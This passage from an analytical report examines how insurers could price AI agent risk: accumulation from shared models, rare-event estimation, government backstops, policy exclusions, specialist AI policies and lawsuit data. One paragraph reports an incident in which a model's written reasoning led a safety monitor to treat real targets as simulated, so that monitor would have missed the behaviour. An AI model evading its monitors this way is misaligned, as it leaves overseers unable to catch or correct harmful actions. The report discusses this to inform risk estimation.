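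The method did best on simulated customers, where it cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But the simulator had generated each log from the true probability of failure, so the logs were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real coding logs, the score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test also measured failed tasks, not insurance claims. The researchers present their results as a way to compare policies, not as final rates.

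They also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions. An agent that can do anything has no set of comparable past tasks, however many logs it produces. The restriction would help even an insurer that rejected the scoring formula decide what to count.

### When every policy depends on one model

Pricing each task accurately doesn't protect an insurer from accumulation, which could happen like this:

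1. A developer supplies one model to thousands of firms, which build their own agents on it.
2. The developer releases an update with a fault, such as a tendency to treat draft payments as approved.
3. Agents at all these firms make the same mistake within days.
4. The firms claim under several kinds of policy, including crime, cyber and professional liability.
5. Insurers turn to their reinsurers, which receive claims from many insurers at once.

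Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 loss. The losses could be independent, or they could all occur together because every policyholder relies on the same model.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Claims in a typical year | 80 to 120 | 0 |
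| Loss in a 1-in-200 bad year | $6.3 million | $500 million |

EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. That takes about $1.3 million beyond the expected loss if failures are independent and $495 million if they are shared. If investors want an 8% return on this capital, each yearly premium rises by about $10 in the first case and $3,960 in the second. The same $50,000 of cover would then cost $510 or $4,460 before other expenses. Leung and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that a premium covering the largest shared loss would be more than any customer would plausibly pay.

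Selling more policies solves the first problem but not the second. With 10,000 independent policies, the average loss per policy varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about $50. With a million policies, this falls to $5. For shared failures, it stays at about $4,975 regardless of the number of policies. In the notation of *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, the variance of the average loss approaches

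q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²,

where q is the yearly probability of the shared failure. The number of policies doesn't appear in this limit.

Real portfolios will have both kinds of failure, and a small proportion of shared failures is enough to account for most of the variance in the total loss. Suppose each policy has a 0.9% chance of failing alone and a 0.1% chance of failing with all the others. Shared failures then make up a tenth of the expected loss but more than 99.9% of the variance. Because they occur once in 1,000 years on average, the 1-in-200 test would miss them entirely.

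The size of the shared part today is uncertain. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or that insurers can manage it through exclusions, because most uses are still narrow. They expect this to change quickly as firms start to depend on a few providers. CSIS is more worried and compares the structure of the risk to terrorism or a pandemic. Firms that use the same model give it different instructions and permissions, so a fault would rarely hit all of them equally. An insurer can check part of this now by recording which model each customer uses and what the customer's agents are allowed to do.

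### What a clean record proves about a catastrophe

Suppose no shared model failure has caused a catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's launch. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate is 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes per year, so the record is compatible with one every 16 months. Showing that such catastrophes happen less than once a century would take 300 years without one.

An analyst could count three large providers separately and get 12 provider-years, which lowers the upper limit to 0.25 catastrophes per provider per year. That assumes the providers fail independently and that a model from 2023 provides evidence about one from 2026. With the six-month half-life used earlier, the clean record of old models is such weak evidence about new ones that the whole industry's clean record never counts for more than 8.7 months, and the upper limit never falls below about 4 catastrophes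 per year.

### Estimates without precedents

Engineers and insurers have several ways to estimate the probability of an event they have never seen. Most of these methods break the event into parts, and data exist for some of those parts.

Near misses, such as the malicious code that a reviewer refused in AISI's test, happen more often than disasters. Suppose a group of software projects records 20 such attempts a year, reviewers miss one in 50, and one in 100 of the missed attempts causes a catastrophe. The rate of catastrophes is then 20 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.004 per year, or one in 250 years. The projects can count the attempts and estimate the miss rate by testing reviewers with planted faults. The share of missed attempts that cause a catastrophe is still a guess, and it affects the result as much as the other two factors.

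**Fault trees** start from a disaster and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a developer produces two dangerous updates a year, its tests miss one in ten, and its customers' monitoring fails to stop one in 20 of those. The estimate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 disasters per year. If the tests and monitoring share a weakness, so that monitoring fails to stop half the dangerous updates the tests miss, the estimate rises to 0.1.

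One AI model often monitors another, so their failures may not be independent. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the first monitor as if they were independent would have underestimated the risk.

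Catastrophe models, which insurers use for hurricanes, simulate thousands of possible years. For each simulated storm, they estimate the damage to insured buildings in its path and add up the claims. An AI version would use a list of which customers rely on which AI model instead of a map of buildings. If 5,000 customers use a model that fails for a day, and a fifth of them lose an average of $40,000, the insurer pays $40 million. The insurer can calculate this figure without knowing how often such failures happen, and can use it to decide how many such customers to accept. To set a premium, it also needs to know how often they happen. Leung and colleagues suggest that providers' status pages and reports on past outages can help with this, though the data are sparse. These sources are less useful for estimating how often a harmful update occurs that leaves the service running.

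In **structured expert judgment**, specialists give ranges instead of single numbers, and the organizer checks how reliable their ranges are. Each expert gives 90% intervals for, say, 20 quantities whose true values the organizer knows. About 18 of the intervals should contain the true value. If only 8 do, the expert is overconfident and gets little weight when the organizer combines the answers to the real question. This is better than averaging confident opinions, but someone who judges past outages well may still know little about a kind of failure that has never occurred.

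The main argument for using these methods is that insurers can't avoid estimating the risk. An insurer that sells a policy without an explicit estimate still assumes that the risk is no greater than the premium covers. A written estimate lets others see and challenge each assumption. The nuclear insurers mentioned earlier had very little data, yet their figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

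The main objection is that nobody can check the estimate against outcomes in time for it to matter. Suppose one team estimates a shared failure at 1 in 100 years and another at 1 in 1,000. Their pure premiums differ by a factor of ten. After ten years without a failure, the evidence favors the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a failure. The nuclear estimate was easier to check because many reactors ran for decades. An insurer choosing among today's methods can't know which will turn out as well.

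The objection is right about the overall risk estimate, but it applies less to the estimate's components. A developer can measure how often its tests catch planted faults, and an insurer can measure how many of its customers share a model. These figures are good enough to compare safeguards and cap the loss from any one model, but not to distinguish a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk. A premium that depends on that difference is therefore based mostly on judgment.

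### The case for a government backstop

When insurers can't estimate the frequency of a shared loss and can't afford the capital to cover it, the government could pay for the most extreme part of the loss. CSIS recommends that Congress "prepare—but stage" a layered backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, reactor operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer. CSIS also points to the federal program that shares insured losses from terrorism.

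Private insurance is small compared with the possible losses. According to CSIS, OpenAI can reportedly obtain only about $300 million of insurance, while California's definition of a catastrophic incident starts at $1 billion of damage. Specialist AI policies have much lower limits than OpenAI's.

In the invented portfolio, suppose insurers pay the first $50 million of the $500 million shared loss, AI developers jointly pay the next $150 million after the event, and the government pays the remaining $300 million. The expected loss is still $500 per policy per year, but insurers need capital only for the first $50 million, which costs about $396 per policy instead of $3,960. The full cost per policy falls from $4,460 to $896, because a government can borrow after a disaster instead of setting money aside in advance.

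Under the scheme, the government still needs to estimate the failure rate to price its layer. If it assumes one failure in 100 years, it collects $3 million a year. If the true rate is one in 20 years, it should collect $15 million, and taxpayers cover the difference. Trout and colleagues consider the risk currently low or manageable, which is a reason to wait before committing public money. But excluding such failures from coverage only moves the loss from the insurer to its customers, and Congress would have little time to design a scheme after a disaster.

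A government backstop could also make developers less careful, because they would no longer bear the full cost of the worst failures. Leung and colleagues see little danger of this among the firms that buy insurance, because those firms don't control the model. Since developers do, it makes sense to charge them for the backstop. A fee that rises with the number of firms relying on a model would discourage concentration, and the government could calculate it from usage data without waiting for a catastrophe.

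## How insurers price AI risk without a long loss record

Insurers have to decide whether to cover AI, and at what price, before they have good data, so their decisions are some evidence about what they know. An insurer may refuse to cover AI because it can't estimate how often losses will happen, because it can't predict how courts will rule, or because it fears thousands of claims from one faulty model.

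### Why insurers are excluding AI

Many American insurers build their commercial liability policies from standard forms that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, publishes. Its forms now include three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
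- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that deals with a firm's products and completed work.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites the news site The Information, which reported that by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. These figures count insurers and requests, so they don't show how many policies exclude AI. AIG, for example, asked for the option but has said it has no current plans to use it. Jergler expects nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until customers start renewing their policies.

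A lack of data on AI losses can't fully explain the exclusions. As with payment fraud, a general liability insurer can set a price without knowing which claims involved AI. Its total claims already include any AI losses so far, and these appear to be small. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, on "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers seem worried that past totals will stop predicting future ones, which concerns the fifth of the five conditions.

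Legal uncertainty is one source of that worry. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes open questions about who is responsible for an AI system and who should pay when it causes harm. Contracts already shift much of the cost to the firms that use AI. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer could then refuse a claim without showing that AI caused the loss, and the customer would bear the loss.

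Insurers also worry about accumulation, the risk that one failure causes many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". An insurer could therefore exclude AI even if it had excellent data on individual chatbot errors.

CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a table of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight types of policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked as excluded. The table is weak evidence because it is based on a 2023 Aon analysis that predates the ISO forms, and because some of the combinations would be excluded even without AI. Directors' liability insurance, for instance, wouldn't normally pay for any product recall.

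If general insurers use the exclusions widely, their files will contain fewer AI losses even if AI causes more harm, because excluded losses mostly won't become claims. Specialist insurers could build a clearer record, since they know which customers bought cover for AI, but it would include only the firms that choose to buy it.

### What the insurability scores show

Insurers often judge new risks by criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, an international body of insurance companies, applied nine of them to generative AI. Five are actuarial: randomness of losses, maximum possible loss, average loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry. The other four cover premiums, coverage limits, public policy and the law. For each criterion, the paper judged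 whether generative AI posed minimal challenges, posed some challenges, or violated it under traditional insurance models.

CSIS gives two different accounts of the result. In its list of key judgments, generative AI fails three criteria (information asymmetry, loss frequency and maximum possible loss), and the other six are in doubt. In the body of the paper, generative AI fails on average loss instead of loss frequency, is under strain on five criteria and passes one. The second account matches the association's summary, in which Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

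The difference changes the apparent reason for insurers' reluctance. Jia and colleagues say that loss frequency is hard to estimate because data are limited and uses vary widely. But they don't count it among the worst problems, and they expect losses to become frequent enough in the medium term. CSIS's description of the five criteria under strain covers premiums, limits, public policy and the law, so the one criterion that passed must be either randomness or loss frequency.

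These scores summarize expert opinion, and Jia and colleagues call them inherently subjective. Each score also covers all of generative AI, from a copyright claim against a developer to a wrong answer from a shop's chatbot. Their judgment on information asymmetry has more direct support from their survey, in which the firms that used generative AI most, or had already suffered severe failures, were the keenest on insurance. An insurer's first customers may therefore be riskier than average, and a rate based on their claims would be too high for everyone else.

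### AI losses under other labels

Insurers may already hold more data on AI losses than they can identify. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI is second in Allianz's annual ranking of business risks but isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in its claims data. Allianz says many AI losses are recorded as cyber, directors' liability or product liability claims, and most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, says the confirmed losses are almost certainly only a small part of the total.

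Daum and Doyle could both be right, because a claim that nobody labels as AI-related isn't counted as AI claim activity. There are signs of such claims in at least one line of insurance, lawyers' liability cover, which is where claims over invented citations would appear. Underwriters in that line report AI-related claims and rising losses (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

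An insurer that doesn't record AI involvement in claims could estimate it from past files, without waiting for new claims. Suppose it reviews a random sample of 2,000 closed professional liability claims and finds that AI contributed to 60. The share is 3%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 3.8%. If the insurer received 5 claims per 1,000 policies, about 0.15 per 1,000 policies involved AI. This would be a minimum, because employees often use AI tools without recording it. To avoid repeating the review, the insurer could add a question about AI to its claims form.

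### What specialist policies pay for

A few insurers sell policies written for AI risk. These policies differ most in what triggers a payment, and the trigger determines what data the insurer needs.

Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure that covers poor model performance. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the model does worse. According to Jia and colleagues, Munich Re's experts first examine the model, and the price depends on its error rate. A payout doesn't require a lawsuit, so the insurer doesn't need to estimate how often an error causes harm or how much the harmed person receives, which were the two most uncertain factors in the cost of chatbot mistakes.

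Suppose a lender uses a model to check documents, and the policy pays $1,000 for each error above a rate of 5% in a year's 10,000 decisions. The insurer tests the model on 2,000 documents and finds 80 errors, or 4%. It can then price the policy as follows:

1. The test result has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, and chance will move the year's actual error rate by about 0.20 points around its true value.
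2. Combining the two, by adding their squares and taking the square root, gives 0.48 points.
3. The threshold is one point above the test result, or 2.08 standard deviations, so the policy has about a 2% chance of paying.
4. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the expected payment is about $325.

This assumes that the lender's documents are like the test documents and that the model doesn't change. If differences between testing and actual use add uncertainty to the error rate with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chance of paying rises to 18% and the expected payment rises to $11,100, 34 times what it is under those assumptions. Testing 200,000 documents instead of 2,000 would lower the chance of paying only from 18% to 16%. The insurer needs to know how well its tests have predicted error rates in use, and it can learn that from earlier customers even if none of them filed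 a claim.

However, payments under such a policy don't closely match the customer's losses. A model's error rate can stay below 5% even though one error costs millions, or exceed 5% with errors that cause no losses.

Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI. American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* gives copyright and discrimination suits as examples. Armilla covers regulatory violations, as well as legal costs and damages when a model underperforms or invents facts. The Chinese insurer PICC is piloting a policy for firms whose AI-generated content infringes someone's copyright or portrait rights or harms their reputation.

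To price these policies, an insurer has to estimate how often customers will face legal claims and how much each claim will cost. Error rates alone can't provide those estimates. Testudo and PICC cover claims first made during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened. This makes their own records easier to use because they know roughly how many claims they have at the end of the year, although the cost of those claims may take years to settle.

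Other insurers add AI cover to existing policies. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. It can start from each line's claims record and adjust for AI, but without separate records of AI claims, it must use judgment to set the adjustment. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, and may not protect a firm that only uses ChatGPT. An insurer can inspect a customer's own model much more easily than one the customer rents.

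CSIS reports coverage limits of up to $25 million per customer at Armilla and up to $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). These limits protect the insurer against the largest losses, but they aren't evidence that it can estimate how often such losses occur.

None of these insurers appears to have published how many AI policies it has sold and how many claims it has received. Munich Re could probably contribute the most data because it has eight years of policies. Even a record with no claims would be useful if it included the number of policy-years, because an outsider could then apply the rule of three.

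### Turning test results into a price

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should base the price of covering AI agents largely on testing, because claims data go out of date too quickly. They compare this to cyber insurance, where insurers simulate attacks on a customer's network to judge its security. The lead author works for AIUC, which has no claims histories and so would benefit if insurers relied more on tests. The argument still has merit, because an insurer can test a new version of an agent before that version has caused any losses.

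In outline, an insurer would build the price from these parts:

- Results from realistic tasks, from "red teaming", in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and where relevant from "chaos testing", in which they deliberately break parts of the system around it.
- The agent's design and safeguards, such as whether it can make payments without approval.
- The customer's sector, because the same mistake may cost more in a hospital than in a shop.
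- How much the customer uses the agent, ideally from the model provider's records.
- An extra charge for accumulation.

A test score is only the starting point, because it counts errors and the insurer pays claims. The insurer has to estimate the ratio between the two, and it can update that ratio with the same formula it would use for a claim rate. Suppose tests imply that the agents it covers will make 200,000 errors in a year. It guesses that one error in 10,000 leads to a claim and gives this guess the weight of 4 claims from 40,000 errors. If 35 claims then arrive, the new estimate is

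(4 + 35) / (40,000 + 200,000) = 1.6 claims per 10,000 errors.

Now suppose that an update halves the number of errors. The insurer can multiply the expected 100,000 errors by the ratio of claims to errors and forecast about 16 claims. An insurer that had recorded only claims per policy would have to discard much of its record or assume that the new version was as risky as the old one. Tests can therefore make old claims useful for longer if the ratio stays stable, but it may not. If the update removed only trivial errors, the remaining 100,000 could still produce close to 35 claims.

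The insurer also has to check whether the scores predict claims. It could divide its customers into two equal groups, with better and worse scores, and compare their claims. If the worse-scoring group's true claim rate is twice the other group's, about 70 claims in total would give the insurer an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate is only 20% higher, the insurer would need about 950 claims. An insurer could therefore confirm that a test is a strong predictor long before it had the 1,082 claims that are the standard for setting a rate, but only if the claims are independent.

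Insurers also ask about safeguards directly. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a customer governs its use of AI. One specialist quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* can't confirm that such governance is a standard or decisive factor across the industry. The same comparison of claims would show whether customers' answers justify a discount.

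Public test scores may not help insurers much. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that leading models now do so well on public benchmarks that insurers can't use the scores to evaluate them. Developers have also restricted access to some of their most capable models. Gallagher Re concludes that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Testing a customer's own system on the tasks it will perform avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't depend on a public benchmark. But a customer that knows the tests in advance could tune its agent to pass them.

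### Lawsuits as a substitute for claims

Without claims data, insurers have turned to court records. Lawsuits are closer to liability claims than news reports are, because liability insurers often have to pay for a customer's defence even when the customer wins. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. CSIS, which attributes the underlying data to Testudo, also cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against American businesses in 2025 alone. The one-year figure is higher than the six-year figure because the two counts define an AI lawsuit differently.

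CSIS reports that the cumulative number of generative AI lawsuits grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That total would have grown even if people had filed fewer suits each year. The annual growth rate is more informative, and it rose from 59% in 2023–24 to 137% in 2024–25.

Whether companies became more likely to face a lawsuit depends on how the analyst measures exposure. In a McKinsey survey that Jia and colleagues cite, the share of organizations using generative AI rose only from 65% in early 2024 to 71% in 2025. Dividing the growth in lawsuits by that growth suggests that lawsuits per organization using AI roughly doubled. But Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, so lawsuits per dollar spent fell by about 40% or more. The periods don't match exactly, but matching them wouldn't resolve the conflict. An insurer needs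 the first rate if it charges per company and something like the second if it charges by usage.

#### Who gets sued, and for what

Lawsuits also give a different picture of AI harm from incident databases. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions about AI with entries in the AI Incident Database:

| Type of harm | Share of court opinions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
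| Intellectual property (closest incident category: loss of value in human work) | 28.8% | 0.2% |
| Discrimination and unequal performance (closest court category: justice and equity) | 4.7% | 14.9% |
| AI safety problems, failures and limitations | No clear equivalent | 26.4% |

The categories match only loosely, but differences in definition can't fully explain a gap as large as the one for intellectual property. Copyright owners often know what they own and can afford lawyers, while someone rejected by an algorithm may not know they have a claim. The comparison also leaves out most lawsuits that settle before a judge writes an opinion.

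For an insurer, who gets sued matters as much as the type of harm. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI rather than develop it "barely register". Those companies make up most of an insurance broker's customers. They may face little risk, or they may have started using AI too recently for lawsuits to have reached court. The study's ratio of about one lawsuit to three incidents doesn't settle which explanation is right. Nor is it the share of incidents that lead to a lawsuit, because an incident can produce several suits or none, and a suit can concern something that no database recorded.

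#### The $1.5 billion settlement

Lawsuits are an even poorer guide to severity, because one large case can dominate the average. In the largest AI loss on record, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its use of pirated books to build its models. If the other 699 lawsuits in a collection of 700 cost $100,000 each, the average cost would be $100,000 without the settlement and $2.2 million with it. With the settlement included, the coefficient of variation would be about 25, and full credibility for the pure premium would take roughly 690,000 claims.

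CSIS argues that generative AI has no stable average loss. It cites four outcomes of what it calls the same underlying failure, a system that confidently generates false content: the C$812 award against Air Canada, a $25 million deepfake theft from the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But Anthropic's case was about how it obtained books, not about false output. Criminals used AI deliberately to steal from Arup, and the $110 million is what a plaintiff demanded. An actuary would put these four cases in different classes. Losses within each class would still vary widely, though probably by less than the six orders of magnitude that CSIS describes.

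CSIS reports that Anthropic is paying the settlement from its own funds, so it was not an ordinary insurance loss either. Even if an insurer had covered it with a $25 million limit, the average insured loss in the invented collection would be about $136,000. The case matters a lot to insurers of AI developers, and much less to an insurer of shops that use chatbots.

### What cyber insurance can teach

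Insurers often compare AI risk with cyber risk, which also had little data at first. According to CSIS, the first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow cover and low limits. Over the following two decades, ISO introduced exclusions that removed digital losses from standard policies, and specialists sold separate cover. Between 2013 and 2017, large breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax gave insurers a better record for setting prices.

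Ransomware then changed the pattern of losses. Many earlier claims had been about stolen data, but criminals increasingly locked companies out of their own systems and demanded payment, which added ransoms and lost business to the cost. Such a change can greatly affect the price even when the old record is good. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 policy-years of data with 1,000 data-theft claims averaging $100,000. This record is almost fully credible, with a relative error of only 3% in the claim frequency, and it gives a pure premium of $1,000. If ransomware adds another claim per 100 policy-years at an average of $350,000, the pure premium rises to $4,500, more than four times the old estimate.

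Insurers can't use credibility formulas to predict a new kind of crime. techUK (2026) concludes that even after 15 to 20 years of data, past cyber incidents are of limited use for predicting future ones because the threats change so quickly. Leading cyber insurers now scan customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying only on old claims, and this practice supports the case for testing AI.

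AI may change the pattern of cyber losses again. CSIS cites Gallagher Re's finding that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. William Altman of the modelling firm CyberCube points out that the cost of a ransomware team used to limit how many companies were worth attacking. If AI makes attacks cheap, small businesses that criminals used to ignore could start to have losses that no one would have expected from their records.

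The cyber market also shows that selling policies doesn't automatically produce shared data. According to techUK, companies kept quiet about breaches because they feared lawsuits, and insurers often sent lawyers to investigate before sending technical staff. Customers could also choose insurers that asked fewer questions about security. Specialist AI insurers could have the same problems, and waiting 20 years wouldn't fix them.

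### Whether AI can be priced

Some researchers who study AI insurance doubt that traditional methods will work. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, a magazine article for actuaries, say generative AI losses are hard to predict. Schneider and Szpruch, in *The New Frontier*, argue that insurers must rethink how they measure risk for systems that can plan and act on their own. Trout and colleagues expect even an insurer with a large private store of claims data to lose its advantage quickly as the data age.

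Actuaries developed credibility formulas and catastrophe models to price risks that lack a long loss record. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* compares its use of scenarios to the early years of cyber, terrorism and pandemic insurance. Insurers also don't need to understand how a model works internally. Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, suggests in the Geneva Association's report that they judge an application by how well it predicts.

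Insurers have methods for pricing risk without a long loss record, but each needs an input that may be missing for AI. Credibility formulas need a comparable product or a defensible prior estimate. Catastrophe models need some evidence about how strongly losses are linked. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which treats AI subscriptions as a form of insurance, describes the tools for modeling catastrophes as mature but finds no historical AI catastrophe losses to calibrate them. The only option it identifies is to calibrate them on similar events, such as cloud outages and faulty software updates.

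How much a short loss record matters depends on the size of the policy, because an insurer can sell cover without knowing the claim rate precisely, as long as it is confident that the rate is low enough for the price. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two-thirds of businesses said they would pay at least 10% more for cover that included generative AI. Suppose a firm pays $5,000 a year for liability insurance and would pay another $500 for this cover. If $300 of that is available for losses and the average AI claim costs $100,000, the insurer breaks even at 3 claims per 1,000 policy-years. By the rule of three, 1,000 policy-years without a claim would make it 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. An insurer that added the cover to several thousand policies could collect that much data within months, although it would have to wait a little longer for late claims.

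A policy with a $25 million limit is much harder to justify this way. Suppose the premium leaves $30,000 a year for losses. Counting only losses that use up the whole limit, the insurer breaks even if one happens every 830 policy-years or so. Confirming that the rate is no higher would take 2,500 policy-years without such a loss. A specialist insurer with 200 customers would need more than 12 years to accumulate that record, and its customers would replace their models many times in that period.
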